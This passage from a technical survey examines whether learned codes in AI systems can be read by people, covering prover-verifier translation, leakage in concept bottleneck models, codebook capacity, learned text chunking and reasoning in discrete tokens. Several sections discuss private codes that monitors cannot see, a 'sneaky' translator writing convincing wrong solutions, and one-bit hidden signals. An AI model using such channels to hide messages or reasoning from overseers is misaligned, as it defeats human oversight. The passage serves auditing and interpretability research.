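Kim and Lee propose splitting the work between two models. The developer trains the first, a solver, only for correct answers and then freezes it. The second, a translator, rewrites each of the solver's solutions in a form that a small verifier can check, and must keep the solver's final answer. A sneaky translator, which has access to the correct answer, tries to write convincing solutions that reach a wrong one. Kim and Lee also redefine completeness to require only that the verifier accept correct solutions, so a system that sometimes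 errs can still count as checkable.

In Kim and Lee's experiment, the solver scored 57.0 per cent on 1,024 test problems. The solver and translator together scored 56.9 per cent, because the translator kept the solver's answer 99.8 per cent of the time. A single prover trained in the ordinary game scored 22.3 per cent. That comparison probably exaggerates the benefit of separating the solver from the translator, because the single prover had no room to reason before writing its proof, which Kim and Lee name as another possible main cause of its low score. They used small models from 2023 and 2024 and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check.

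A translation can show that the solver's answer is right, but it may not show how the solver reached it. The translator can construct a new argument for the answer, because the game does not require the argument to match the solver's computation. A similar risk arises when a trained model describes a network's internal states in words, since the words may themselves become a private code.

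## Giving parts of the code names: concept bottlenecks and leakage

A developer can also decide in advance what each part of the code should mean and train the encoder to match. In a concept bottleneck model, the encoder turns a photograph of a bird into a list of named concepts, such as wing colour and beak shape, and the decoder predicts the species from that list alone. The training photographs must be labelled with every concept as well as the species. One widely used set of bird photographs has labels for 112 yes-or-no attributes and 200 species.

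The names let a person see what information the decoder received. They also let a person correct a wrong entry and rerun the decoder, which researchers call an intervention. Both uses assume that the value labelled "black wings" depends only on whether the wings are black, which is not true when there is leakage.

*Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models* (Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues, 2025) gives a medical example. A model recommends cancer treatment from a local biopsy, using concepts such as tumour grade. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, but none of the model's concepts records this. Training may lead the model to encode signs of spread in its value for tumour grade. A doctor reading the grade will not see those signs, and will overwrite them if they correct it.

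### Three ways to train the pair

Let x be the input, c the true concepts and y the true label. The encoder g predicts the concepts and the decoder f predicts the label. L_c is the loss on the concepts and L_y the loss on the label. Parisini and colleagues credit Koh and colleagues (2020) with three ways of training:

| Training | Encoder | Decoder |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | g minimises L_c(g(x), c) | f minimises L_y(f(c), y) |
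| Sequential | g minimises L_c(g(x), c), then stays fixed | f minimises L_y(f(g(x)), y) |
| Joint | g and f together minimise λL_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y) | (same loss) |

In independent training, the decoder learns from the true concepts instead of the encoder's output, so the two cannot develop a convention. In sequential training, the label loss does not affect the encoder, but the decoder can still exploit any pattern that the predicted values happen to contain. In joint training, the label loss also changes the encoder. The weight λ sets the strength of the concept loss, and at λ = 0 the model is an ordinary network in which nothing ties the values to the concepts they are named after.

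Leakage also depends on the form of the concept values. A hard concept is either 0 or 1, while a soft concept is a probability between 0 and 1. A logit is the same probability written as log-odds, which can be any number. A hard value holds at most one bit, but a soft one can hold much more. Hard values alone do not rule out leakage, since 112 of them have more than enough capacity to identify one of 200 species. Parisini and colleagues therefore reserve the name "hard" for models that also use independent training, which have no leakage by construction.

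### A label hidden between 0.81 and 0.89

Suppose two equally common species both have black wings and differ only in the beak, and "black wings" is the only concept on the list. The photographs are slightly blurred, so an encoder trained on the concept alone outputs 0.85 for every bird. A jointly trained encoder could output 0.89 for species A and 0.81 for species B. Both values count as "present" under the usual threshold of 0.5, so concept accuracy stays perfect.

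Let the decoder compute the probability of species A as σ(100(v − 0.85)), where v is the concept value and σ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. It then gives the correct species a probability of 0.982. With the usual logarithmic loss, in natural logarithms, the averages are:

| | 0.85 for every bird | 0.89 for A, 0.81 for B |
|---|---|---|
| Concept loss | 0.1625 | 0.1636 |
| Label loss | 0.693 | 0.018 |

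The signal adds 0.0011 to the concept loss and subtracts 0.675 from the label loss, so it lowers the total loss unless λ is above about 600. Developers can't simply set λ that high, because in experiments by Parisini and colleagues, training often failed at values above roughly 10, where the label loss had too little influence. As with L2X's single pixels, the private code has a lower loss than the readable one.

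Rounding the values to 0 or 1 removes the signal, so the decoder goes back to guessing between the two species. When a person confirms that the wings are black by setting the value to 1, the decoder becomes almost certain of species A, even if the bird belongs to species B and the model had correctly identified it as B before the change.

Parisini and colleagues show the same effect in a model trained with two yes-or-no concepts and a label that is "yes" if either concept is. With λ = 1, the soft values for the first concept also shifted with the second concept and the label. With λ = 0.01, they were distributed more like the label than like the concept. The model with λ = 1 had essentially the same concept accuracy as a hard model, so a developer who checked only accuracy would have missed the leakage.

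### Two measures of leakage

Parisini and colleagues distinguish leakage about the label from leakage about other concepts. Let I(a; b) be the mutual information between two quantities, meaning the number of bits that knowing one reveals about the other, and let H be the entropy, the number of bits needed to settle a quantity completely. With ĉᵢ for the predicted value of concept i and cᵢ for its true value, concept-task leakage is

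CTLᵢ = max(0, [I(ĉᵢ; y) − I(cᵢ; y)] / H(y)).

A useful concept helps to predict the label, so the score counts only the information about the label that the predicted concept gives beyond what the true concept gives. In the example with two species, H(y) is 1 bit. The true concept is "present" for every bird and gives no information about the species, but the predicted value reveals the species, so the score is (1 − 0)/1 = 1, the maximum.

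Inter-concept leakage between concepts i and j is

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, I(ĉᵢ; ĉⱼ)/√(H(ĉᵢ)H(ĉⱼ)) − I(cᵢ; cⱼ)/√(H(cᵢ)H(cⱼ))).

It is positive when two predicted concepts carry more information about each other than the true concepts do. For example, the predicted values for wing colour and beak shape might rise and fall together even though the two traits are unrelated in the data. This redundancy can help the decoder, because one value can partly make up for another that the encoder got wrong.

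To test the scores, Parisini and colleagues trained models on three synthetic datasets, the bird photographs, and images of skin lesions with 18 concepts. They gave each model's decoder the true concepts and measured how far its accuracy fell below that of a decoder trained on the true concepts. They then compared the scores with this gap. Models with the same accuracy can differ widely in this gap. On images of simple 3D shapes, two soft models with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01 both predicted every concept and every label correctly. When all concepts were replaced by their true values, the first model matched the decoder trained on true concepts, and the second fell 67 percentage points short.

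CTL correlated with this shortfall in all eight settings, with coefficients from 0.49 on skin lesions to 0.84 on the 3D shapes. ICL's coefficients ranged from 0.41 to 0.86 and were statistically significant in five settings. Those of an older measure, the Oracle Impurity Score, ranged from −0.06 to 0.82. The older score also varied widely when recomputed on the same model, because each computation trains new networks, and it was well above zero for hard models, which cannot leak. CTL and ICL stayed close to zero for those models. Parisini and colleagues claim that both their scores systematically outperform the older one. Their results support this for CTL, but ICL had a slightly lower correlation than the older score in three settings.

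They then used the scores to look for causes of leakage. Leakage fell as λ rose, but it never reached zero in the soft and logit models, and it stayed higher in the logit models. Removing some of the concepts that the label depends on increased leakage in 14 of 15 comparisons. Using a linear decoder when the label was not a linear function of the concepts increased it in 7 of 9. The last result is awkward for designers, who often choose a linear decoder to make the model easier to interpret.

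Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define leakage as the information about the label that the predicted concepts add once the true concepts are known:

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c).

For a single concept, the two definitions are connected by an identity that follows from the chain rule for mutual information:

I(ĉ; y) − I(c; y) = I(ĉ; y | c) − I(c; y | ĉ).

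The left side is CTL before scaling. The first term on the right is the leakage that Makonnen and colleagues measure, and the second is the information about the label that the true concept has but the predicted value has lost. If a poorly predicted concept loses half a bit of this information and gains half a bit about the label from elsewhere, CTL is zero although half a bit has leaked. With several concepts, CTL can also be high when the conditional measure is zero. In the task where the label is "yes" if either concept is "yes", the true concepts determine the label, so the conditional measure is zero whatever the encoder does. CTL can still be high because it compares each predicted value only with its own concept.

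Makonnen and colleagues estimate the two entropies by training one classifier to predict the label from the true concepts and another to predict it from both the true and the predicted concepts. The estimate therefore depends on the family of classifiers, as V-information does. They tested the estimate on artificial data with controllable leakage. The first b input features determined the true concepts. The remaining features affected the label and leaked into the "predicted" concepts, which the researchers computed with a formula. Raising b leaves fewer features to leak, so it should lower the estimate. They tried 30 values of b with 500, 2,000 or 10,000 examples, 500 or 2,500 features, 50 or 200 concepts and two noise levels, averaging five runs per combination.

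The estimates fell with b in nearly all settings, but their stability depended on the classifier. Boosted decision trees (XGBoost) gave the steadiest trend, while a small neural network became erratic when noise was high. Random forests often gave negative estimates, which are impossible for a true amount of information, and sometimes their estimates hardly changed with b. The experiment checks whether the estimates move in the right direction, but not whether their size is right. Only one preliminary experiment used concepts from a trained model, and in it leakage fell as λ rose. No experiment used real data.

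### When the score is taken in the wrong place

A leakage score covers only the values it is computed on, and some architectures, such as the popular concept embedding models, pass label information through other values. For each concept, the encoder computes one vector for "present" and another for "absent" from the image, and the decoder receives a blend of the two, weighted by the predicted probability. The probabilities have names, but the decoder works from the vectors, which can carry far more information. When Parisini and colleagues increased the weight on the concepts, CTL and ICL computed on the probabilities went down, while the vectors carried more information about other concepts, so anyone who scored only the probabilities would have concluded that the model was improving. They also cite an earlier finding that removing up to 90 per cent of the bird concepts left the accuracy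 of such models essentially unchanged.

In an energy-based concept bottleneck model, the label prediction can bypass the concepts. *Measuring What Matters* (Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues, 2026) included one such model in a synthetic benchmark of cartoon robots. The robots belong to two types, and a known rule determines the type from body parts such as the feet, ears and mouth. The model detects the concepts from an encoding of the image and, until someone corrects a concept, predicts the label from the same encoding. A leakage score computed on the concept predictions could be near zero simply because the label does not come from them. On one automatically labelled set of concepts, correcting at most one concept per robot lowered accuracy from 83.8 to 66.2 per cent, averaged over ten training runs. This drop is consistent with the label prediction not having depended on the concepts before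 the correction.

The encoding itself can carry much information beyond the listed concepts. In *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) measured how much a model's internal representation reduces uncertainty about properties not on the concept list, beyond what the concepts reveal. On Shapes3D, a set of rendered scenes, the reduction was 47.1 per cent for the energy-based model, 45.5 per cent for an ordinary network and 18.1 per cent for a standard concept bottleneck model.

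### Remove the leakage or control it

In a standard concept bottleneck model, all information passes through the concept values, so they are literally a bottleneck. But the concept loss only requires each value to be sufficient to predict its concept, and doesn't exclude other information. In the extreme case, one value could encode the whole image and still satisfy the loss.

Almudévar and colleagues propose to restrict them with a third term in the loss. The value zⱼ that represents concept j should be predictable from the concept alone, so the training program penalises

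γ Σⱼ (zⱼ − tⱼ)²,

up to a constant factor, where tⱼ is 3 if concept j is present and −3 if it is absent. The encoder also adds random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to each value. On a log-odds scale, the 0.81 and 0.89 of the earlier example are 1.45 and 2.09. The penalty pulls both towards 3, and the noise blurs the gap of 0.64 so much that even the best decoder would name the right species only about 63 per cent of the time. The encoder could widen the gap, but the penalty grows with the square of the distance.

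The table compares a standard model with this "minimal" one at the strictest of three settings of γ. Leakage here is the average reduction in uncertainty about hidden properties relevant to the task.

| Dataset | Leakage, standard | Leakage, minimal | Accuracy, standard | Accuracy, minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D (images of objects) | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D (rendered scenes) | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
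| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Birds | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| Animals | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The remedy removed all measured leakage from the two artificial datasets but hardly any from CIFAR-10. Almudévar and colleagues acknowledge that leakage remains difficult to remove completely on varied images. On the artificial datasets, accuracy collapsed once the model had to rely on the concepts, because they carry little information about the label, which is the object's shape.

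With the mildest setting of γ, measured leakage on Shapes3D fell to 2.5 per cent, but accuracy stayed at 100 per cent. Models restricted to hard concept predictions reached only about 30 per cent, so information about the shape must still have been passing through the concept values. The measurement missed it because the only hidden properties it tested were the colours of the floor and the wall.

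*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that the loss of accuracy is a reason to stop trying to eliminate leakage. Real concept lists are nearly always incomplete. If a list of animal traits omits scales, no decoder restricted to the list can reliably recognise a reptile. Unless the missing information reaches the decoder from the image by some other route, the model will be too inaccurate to use.

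His proposal is to permit leakage that meets two conditions, which he calls benign. Each concept's part of the code should split into a component that a correction replaces and a residual that it leaves alone. Taken together, the residuals R should carry what the true concepts C lack:

I(Y; R | C) ≈ I(Y; X | C),

where Y is the label and X the input. He calls this sufficiency. The other condition, localisation, is that the information about a concept which matters for the label should sit in the replaceable component. To encourage both, he adds to the training loss the label loss that results when all concepts are set to their true values, so that the decoder practises on corrected codes. He proves that this favours sufficiency if corrections are already localised. For localisation itself he has no direct method, and suggests that networks tend towards it because it is the simpler solution.

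He tested this on the bird photographs with only 22 of the concepts. The leaky model had 500 unnamed values in addition to those 22, and used the additional loss. It identified 73.3 per cent of the birds, against 47.6 per cent for an independently trained model with no leakage, and the two predicted the concepts about equally well. Both decoders were linear, so he could also compare the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.31 of the five. Two independently trained models that differed only in their random start shared 4.45, and a leaky model without the additional loss shared only 2.01 with the independent one.

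This is good evidence that a leaky model can use its named concepts much as a non-leaky one does, but weaker evidence that a person can understand the prediction. The top five weights do not show how much the 500 unnamed values contribute together, and something other than the 22 concepts accounts for a gain of nearly 26 points. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that when the concept list is incomplete, a non-leaky model cannot fully explain its predictions either. But the non-leaky model's 22 values do determine everything its decoder predicts, even though they are not enough to explain the true species. An overseer who must find out why a model made a decision may prefer the non-leaky model despite its lower accuracy, while someone who mainly needs the right species will choose the leaky one.

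### Correcting a concept by hand

The designs differ most clearly when a person intervenes. In the earlier example, a bird of species B has black wings and a beak that identifies its species, but no concept describes the beak. The encoder predicts "black wings", and a person confirms it.

| Design | What the correction changes | Prediction afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hard concepts, independent training | Nothing; the value was already 1 | Still a guess between A and B |
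| Soft concepts, joint training | Overwrites 0.81, and the signal for B with it | Switches to A, wrongly |
| Minimal model, leakage fully removed | Sets the value to 3, close to where it was | Still roughly a guess |
| Separate unnamed values, trained on corrected codes | Sets the wing value and leaves the beak information alone | Stays at B |

According to Almudévar and colleagues, developers of models that store concepts as log-odds set a concept to "present" by inserting the 95th percentile of the values the encoder produces for it, because the log-odds of an exact "present" are infinite. For "absent", they insert the 5th percentile. In the example, the value for "present" would be 0.89, and the decoder would still switch to species A.

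On real photographs, Almudévar and colleagues found that correcting many concepts could raise the error of standard models, while their minimal models improved with more corrections. On the animal photographs, where all the models leaked little, the methods hardly differed. Espinosa Zarlenga found that several leaky designs stopped benefiting from corrections when the concept list was incomplete, but benefited again once he added his training term. So corrections can still help a leaky model if they do not erase the leaked information and the decoder has learned from corrected codes.

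Skirzyński and colleagues tested for leakage without using true concept values, by rounding each model's own concept answers to 0 or 1. Rounding doesn't change whether a concept is marked present or absent, so a decoder that used only the concepts would lose no accuracy. The test is most revealing on concept sets that other AI models had chosen or labelled. On those sets, replacing the models' answers with true values made nearly every model less accurate. In the worst case, a standard type of model fell from 71.9 to 53.6 per cent, close to chance for telling apart the two robot types. Rounding the models' own answers caused drops of similar size, so the true values had done harm mainly by removing leaked information, and errors in the concepts were not needed to explain it.

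When the concepts were the ones that determine the robot's type, correcting them raised the standard model's accuracy from 84.5 to 92.0 per cent, compared with 88 per cent for an ordinary network.

Skirzyński and colleagues also tested a realistically incomplete list of concepts, which named only the six kinds of foot that appeared in the training images, out of ten. For 40 per cent of the test robots, every foot concept was therefore false, and no concept on the list recorded whether the feet were pointed. With every concept corrected, the standard model was right on 77 per cent of those robots and 92 per cent of the others. The concept embedding model, one of the designs that Espinosa Zarlenga cites as both leaky and correctable, had the missing information in its vectors. A probe trained on robots with the new feet recovered the foot shape with 99 per cent accuracy. A probe trained on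 robots with familiar feet was only 30 to 90 per cent accurate on the new ones, and the model's own decoder had also seen only familiar feet. None of the leaky designs beat the ordinary network with this list, even with perfect corrections. Leakage can supply information missing from the concepts, but the decoder may be unable to use that information on inputs that differ from its training data.

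The benefit also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model both gave the right answer for about 80 per cent of the concepts. The standard model gained 42 per cent of what perfect corrections would have added when the expert corrected it, but only 11 per cent when the language model did. The expert's errors were spread evenly, whereas the language model could only guess whether a robot had knees, the concept that most often needed correcting.

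## Quantised codes and learned segmentation

In the earlier example, the difference between 0.81 and 0.89 could encode a bird's species because a soft concept value can be any number from 0 to 1. Vector quantisation removes that freedom by making the encoder choose each vector in the code from a codebook, a finite list of vectors that the decoder also has. The entries have no names and acquire their meanings during training, but an outsider can list them, count how often each one occurs, and calculate the most information they could convey.

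### Choosing from a codebook

Bubeck, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Good Medical Image Tokenizer?*, describe the standard procedure:

1. The encoder turns the input x into a continuous vector z = E(x). An image produces a grid of such vectors, and each goes through the next two steps separately.
2. The quantiser finds the nearest codebook entry, k* = arg minₖ ‖z − eₖ‖, and passes on its index k*.
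3. The decoder looks up the entry with that index and works from it: x̂ = D(eₖ*).

Suppose the codebook has four entries, (0, 0), (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1), and the encoder produces (0.9, 0.2). The squared distances are 0.85, 0.05, 1.45 and 0.65, so the quantiser picks the second entry. The decoder receives only (1, 0), not the encoder's original vector.

This causes a problem in training. A small change to the encoder's vector usually leaves the choice of entry as it was, so the true gradient is zero and the encoder learns nothing from the decoder's errors. The usual solution is the straight-through estimator, which passes the decoder

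q = z + sg[eₖ* − z],

where sg tells the training program to treat the bracket as a constant. The value of q is exactly eₖ*, but the gradient at q passes to z unchanged. If the decoder would do better with a larger second number, the encoder raises its own second number from 0.2. Nothing changes for the decoder until that number passes 0.5, when the choice switches to (1, 1). Two further loss terms pull the chosen entry towards the encoder's vector and the encoder's vector towards the entry.

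The encoder and decoder therefore still adapt to each other, and a quantised code can be as private as a continuous one.

### Codebook collapse

An entry that the encoder never chooses receives no updates, so it tends to stay unused while the popular entries improve. In codebook collapse, the encoder ends up using only a small part of the list. Two statistics reveal it. If pₖ is the share of all choices that went to entry k, out of K entries, then usage is the fraction of entries with pₖ above zero, and the entropy is

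H = −Σ pₖ log₂ pₖ.

Dividing the entropy H by log₂ K, where K is the number of codebook entries, gives 1 if the encoder uses all entries equally often. With four entries chosen ½, ¼, ¼ and 0 of the time, usage (the share of entries chosen at least once) is 75 per cent and H is 1.5 bits out of a possible 2. Usage alone can mislead, because an entry chosen once in a million times counts as much as one chosen half the time.

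Bubeck and colleagues trained ten kinds of image compressor on twelve medical datasets with more than 700,000 images, changing only the quantiser and the degree of compression. In VQGAN, a widely used design, the share of codebook entries in use fell from 79 per cent to 1.2 per cent as compression along each side of the image increased from a factor of 4 to 16. Several newer designs stayed close to 100 per cent. One of them, SimVQ, generates all its entries through a shared learned layer, so updating one entry also moves the others.

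A codebook can be less varied than it looks even when all its entries are used. In the designs with an explicit codebook, the encoder's vectors lay mostly along a few directions. Their effective number of dimensions was 15 to 54 per cent of the nominal number, compared with 83 to 97 per cent for continuous codes. This had no clear effect on image quality. Linear probes predicted the medical labels about as well from the chosen entries as from the vectors before quantisation, except in two designs that reduce every number to one of two values, where scores fell by roughly 0.02 to 0.05.

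### Counting bits

An image code of 256 tokens, each chosen from 1,024 entries, can pass at most 2,560 bits to the decoder, because each choice carries at most log₂ 1,024 = 10 bits. A code of 256 continuous vectors, each with 4,096 sixteen-bit numbers, has room for 256 × 4,096 × 16 bits, or about 16.8 million.

An auditor can calculate how much of a quantised code remains unexplained, whereas a few hundred explained bits would be only a small part of what continuous vectors can hold. If a description accounts for 200 of the quantised code's 2,560 bits, up to 2,360 remain. If someone labels every entry but each label covers four entries, such as four versions of "blue sky", the labels leave up to 2 bits per token unexplained, or 512 bits for the image. An encoder could use the choice among four nearly identical skies to send the decoder a message that no one would see in the picture.

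These figures bound the capacity of the code and do not measure how much of it the decoder uses. The decoder may ignore all of the 2,360 bits, or it may base its answer on one of them. A single bit is enough for a private signal that means "refuse" or "approve", so limiting capacity does not rule out short hidden messages. It is better at ruling out long ones, though 2,560 bits can still hold a lot of text. Hwang, Wang and Gu (2025), in *Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling*, trained a language model that needs on average 0.715 bits per byte to encode educational web text. At that rate, 2,560 bits could hold about 3,600 characters of English.

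Accounting for entropy can lower the estimate. If the encoder used only 12 of the 1,024 entries, 256 tokens would carry at most 918 bits. But usage is measured on a particular set of test images, and the encoder could still use the other entries on other inputs, so an auditor who needs a guarantee has to assume the full 2,560 bits.

The limit of 10 bits per token also assumes that the decoder receives only indices. Some "soft" quantisers instead pass on a weighted average of several entries, and the limit does not hold for them because the weights are continuous. Bubeck and colleagues trained their image generators on the vectors before quantisation, a common practice in medical imaging. In such a system, the limit applies to the decoder but not to the generator.

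### Giving the entries meanings

One way to find out what an entry stands for is to test whether it appears more often when a known property is present. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) applies this test to V-JEPA 2, a video encoder trained to predict the representation of hidden parts of a clip. Liu kept the encoder frozen and trained a small quantiser with eight entries on its output for 48 clips of five activities. This isn't joint training, and V-JEPA 2 itself never uses the eight symbols, but freezing has the advantage that the encoder cannot adapt to the quantiser.

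Each clip produced 1,568 vectors, and Liu took the most frequent symbol as the symbol for the clip. Three comparisons stood in for physical properties:

| Comparison | Intended property | Symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Archery and bowling | Grip | Archery almost all entry 5; bowling about 90% entry 5, 10% entry 4 |
| Kite flying and high jump | Shape of object | Kite flying about 90% entry 5, 10% entry 4; high jump almost all entry 5 |
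| Marching and archery | Rhythm of movement | Marching about 70% entry 5, 20% entry 4, 10% entry 3; archery almost all entry 5 |

Liu reports p-values of about 0.0001 or less for all three differences. However, the tests treated parts of the same clip as independent observations, and Liu acknowledges that the effective sample is closer to the nine or ten clips per activity. At that size, a single unusual clip is enough to create a difference of about 10 per cent between the groups. Even for marching, if three clips out of 20 are unusual, chance would put all three in the same group of ten about 21 per cent of the time.

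Liu gives the mutual information between symbol and activity as 0.036 bits for the first two comparisons and 0.117 bits for the third. These values match the shares in the table only if the unit is nats, and the correct values in bits are 0.052 and 0.169. Telling two equally common activities apart takes 1 bit, so the symbols provide at most about a sixth of the information needed. The activities also differ in more than the intended property, since the archers were outdoors and the bowlers indoors. The study is more useful as a template for such tests than as evidence about V-JEPA 2.

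The symbols also partly reflect how Liu built the quantiser. Two of the three combinations of settings that Liu tried led to collapse. When Liu averaged the vectors within each time step first, only 5 per cent of the codebook stayed in use and the difference in grip was no longer statistically significant (p = 0.357).

A second approach starts from a concept and looks for the entries that matter to it. The most frequent entries in pictures of dogs tend to represent grass and sky. In *Concept-Centric Token Interpretation for Vector-Quantized Generative Models*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) therefore trained a classifier to recognise the concept from the code. They generated pictures of 1,000 kinds of object with VQGAN and used the classifier's gradients to score each of the 256 tokens in a picture. For each kind of object, they kept the 100 entries that appeared most often among a picture's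 20 highest-scoring tokens.

To check the selection, they blanked out the corresponding patches in new pictures and gave these to four image classifiers that had not been used to choose the entries. One, ResNet50, recognised 56.1 per cent of the intact pictures. Its accuracy fell by 46.6 points when they blanked the patches of the selected entries, about 42 per picture. Blanking the patches of the 100 most frequent entries lowered it by less, 41.9 points, although this removed more patches, about 64 per picture. Another classifier, ViT-B/16, lost only 9.5 and 7.3 points. The method finds patches that matter for recognising the object, but blanking patches doesn't show whether the same entry would mean the same thing in another picture.

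Yang and colleagues also looked for bias in a text-to-image model, DALL-E mini. They found entries typical of pictures of white doctors and of black doctors, then generated 2,000 pictures from a prompt that named only "a doctor in the hospital". Entries typical of white doctors appeared 8.55 times per picture and those typical of black doctors 2.32 times. The ratio depended on how many tokens they considered in each picture, falling from nearly four with the top 20 to about two with the top five. Entries typical of white doctors were more frequent at every setting, which agreed with the pictures themselves.

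### One entry, several meanings

The same codebook entry can mean different things in different places. The decoder computes each part of the picture from several neighbouring tokens, so a dark round patch can become an eye next to fur and a wheel rim next to rubber. The encoder also uses information from outside the patch when it chooses the entry. A dictionary with one definition per entry would miss this. One test is to place the same entry in different surroundings and compare what the decoder draws. Yang and colleagues do something similar when they edit pictures of birds. They search for a combination of entries that their classifier recognises as another species, but change only the tokens at the bird's head. The beak and colours gradually change while the rest of the picture stays the same.

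In speech systems, what a token represents depends heavily on how its encoder was trained. Many systems use both semantic and acoustic tokens. To make semantic tokens, developers usually train an encoder to predict hidden stretches of speech, sort its vectors into clusters, and use each vector's cluster number as its token. Despite their name, these tokens mostly represent the sounds of speech, and they lose much of the speaker's voice. Acoustic tokens come from an encoder and decoder trained jointly to reproduce the recording, so they also have to carry the voice, the room and the background noise.

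Acoustic tokens usually rely on residual quantisation, in which the first codebook approximates the vector and each later codebook approximates the error that remains. An entry in the second codebook therefore corrects whatever the first one supplied, and has no fixed sound of its own.

Semantic and acoustic tokens also differ in capacity. Fifty semantic tokens a second from 500 clusters carry at most 448 bits a second. Acoustic tokens with eight codebooks of 1,024 entries, at 75 steps a second, carry up to 6,000. A person speaking 150 words a minute produces about 15 characters a second, or about 11 bits a second at the rate of Hwang and colleagues' model. A perfect transcript would therefore leave most of either kind's capacity unexplained.

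### Learning where to cut

Most language models divide text into tokens using a vocabulary fixed before training. Hwang and colleagues' model, H-Net, reads raw bytes and learns where to divide them during training. A small encoder produces one vector per byte, and a chunking step keeps only some of these vectors. A large main network processes the remaining vectors, and a small decoder predicts the next byte.

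The cuts depend on how much neighbouring vectors differ. If xₜ is the encoder's vector at byte t, the model computes

pₜ = ½(1 − cos(W_q xₜ, W_k xₜ₋₁)),

where W_q and W_k are learned matrices and cos is the cosine of the angle between the two resulting vectors. It cuts wherever pₜ is at least 0.5. A cosine of 0.8 gives 0.1 and no cut, while a cosine of −0.4 gives 0.7 and a cut. The main network receives only the vectors at the cuts.

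Cutting is a yes-or-no decision, so it raises the same training problem as choosing a codebook entry. Hwang and colleagues also use a straight-through estimator here, and they blend the output at an uncertain cut with the output from earlier cuts so that the loss changes smoothly with pₜ. Without the blending, the number of cuts fluctuated severely during training. They also add a small loss term that pushes the frequency of cuts towards a chosen target, because the model could otherwise keep nearly every vector or hardly any. With a target of one cut per six bytes, the model settled at one per 4.7 or 4.8 bytes.

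The training does not reward cuts that people would recognise, yet the model cut English text mostly at spaces. A version with two stages of chunking first marked spaces and the opening letters of words, then formed larger units, including "the backbone", "such as" and "(ii)". When Hwang and colleagues removed the spaces, the model often still cut between words. Joint training therefore arrived at a partly readable convention by itself, probably because English becomes hard to predict at the start of a new word. The model also learned cuts in human DNA, which has no spaces to compare them with. The larger two-stage model averaged 58.2 per cent on seven language tests, compared with 55.5 per cent for a conventional model trained with the same data and computing power.

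Hwang and colleagues present the boundaries as a gain in interpretability, but a cut around "backbone" does not establish that the vector there stands for that word. The encoder reads from left to right, so the vector it keeps at a cut cannot contain anything about the bytes that follow, and it may summarise much more than the last word. In an illustration with the phrase "new product!", Hwang and colleagues assume that after an uncertain cut in the middle of "product", the vector at the exclamation mark covers "duct!" and not just "ct!". The vectors are also continuous, with 1,024 or more numbers each, so counting bits does not help determine what they represent.

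Finally, the chunks are not a bottleneck, because besides the main network's output, the decoder also receives the encoder's vector for every byte through a linear map. It could therefore use a detail that no chunk contains. The boundaries show how the model divides its work, but finding out what a chunk contains still requires probing its vector.

### Reasoning in learned tokens

Language models often write out their reasoning before they answer, which is slow but lets people read it. *Why Struggle with Continuous Latents?* (Chang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) replaces the written steps with a few discrete tokens and trains a decoder to turn the tokens back into text.

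The researchers first render about a million written solutions to mathematics problems as images. An encoder compresses each image into at most 256 vectors and replaces each vector with the nearest of 10,000 codebook entries. A decoder learns to reproduce the written solution from these entries, and all the parts are trained together. The researchers then add the 10,000 entries to a language model's vocabulary and train the model to produce a solution's entries followed by the answer. Finally, they use reinforcement learning to reward correct answers.

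With a four-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL, the method scored 63.3 per cent on grade-school problems and used 6.5 reasoning tokens on average. Render-of-Thought, which also starts from rendered text but reasons in continuous vectors, scored 37.8 per cent with 32 vectors. Ordinary written reasoning scored 81.2 per cent but used 127 tokens.

Six and a half choices from 10,000 entries carry about 86 bits. The decoder turns them into fluent sentences with names, units and sums, and has to supply a plausible detail wherever the code lacks one. Chang and colleagues show two examples. In one, a runner's metres become miles, and the decoded text gives 180 as the distance "in a sprint" when it is the distance for three sprints. In the other, Eliza becomes Ethan, and her overtime becomes "extra comic pays". The important numbers are right in both, and Chang and colleagues call the errors inconsequential.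 However, a person checking the reasoning could not tell whether the model had confused a sprint with a day's running or the decoder had filled a gap badly.

The reinforcement learning stage also provides some indirect evidence. A separate frozen model answers the question using the decoded text, and the language model earns an extra reward if that answer is correct. Without this reward, accuracy fell from 63.3 to 59.6 per cent. The decoder is frozen at this stage, so it cannot adapt to a new private code. But the separate model also sees the question, so it may solve an easy problem without using the text. The reward also encourages tokens that decode into helpful text, which may not be the text that best describes how the language model reached its answer.

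The language model computes its answer from the tokens without using the decoded text, so the answer and the text could depend on different information in the same tokens. Someone could test this by replacing a token so that the decoded text reads 50 metres instead of 60. The answer should then change from 540 to 450. If it does not, the text describes something that the model was not using.

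## Continuous tokens: comparing them with words, probing them and swapping them

The vision tokens for the street photograph do not come from a codebook, so no one can list all the values they might take. A reader can still look for words that the language model represents similarly, fit a probe for a chosen property such as the colour of the light, or replace a token and see whether the answer changes. These tests measure different things, so a token can pass one and fail another.

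### Which words a token resembles

A language model has a vector for every entry in its vocabulary, and the simplest way to read a vision token is to find the entries with the most similar vectors. A common measure is cosine similarity,

cos(h, e) = (h · e) / (‖h‖ ‖e‖),

where h is the vision token, e is the word's vector, h · e is their inner product (the sum of the products of matching numbers), and ‖h‖ and ‖e‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The result is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

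The model uses input vectors for the words it reads and output vectors to score candidates for the next word. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (Fan, Tong and colleagues, 2026) introduced EmbedLens, which compares a vision token with the input vectors by cosine similarity. An older method, called vocabulary projection or the "logit lens", takes the token's inner product with the output vectors, as the model does when it chooses a word.

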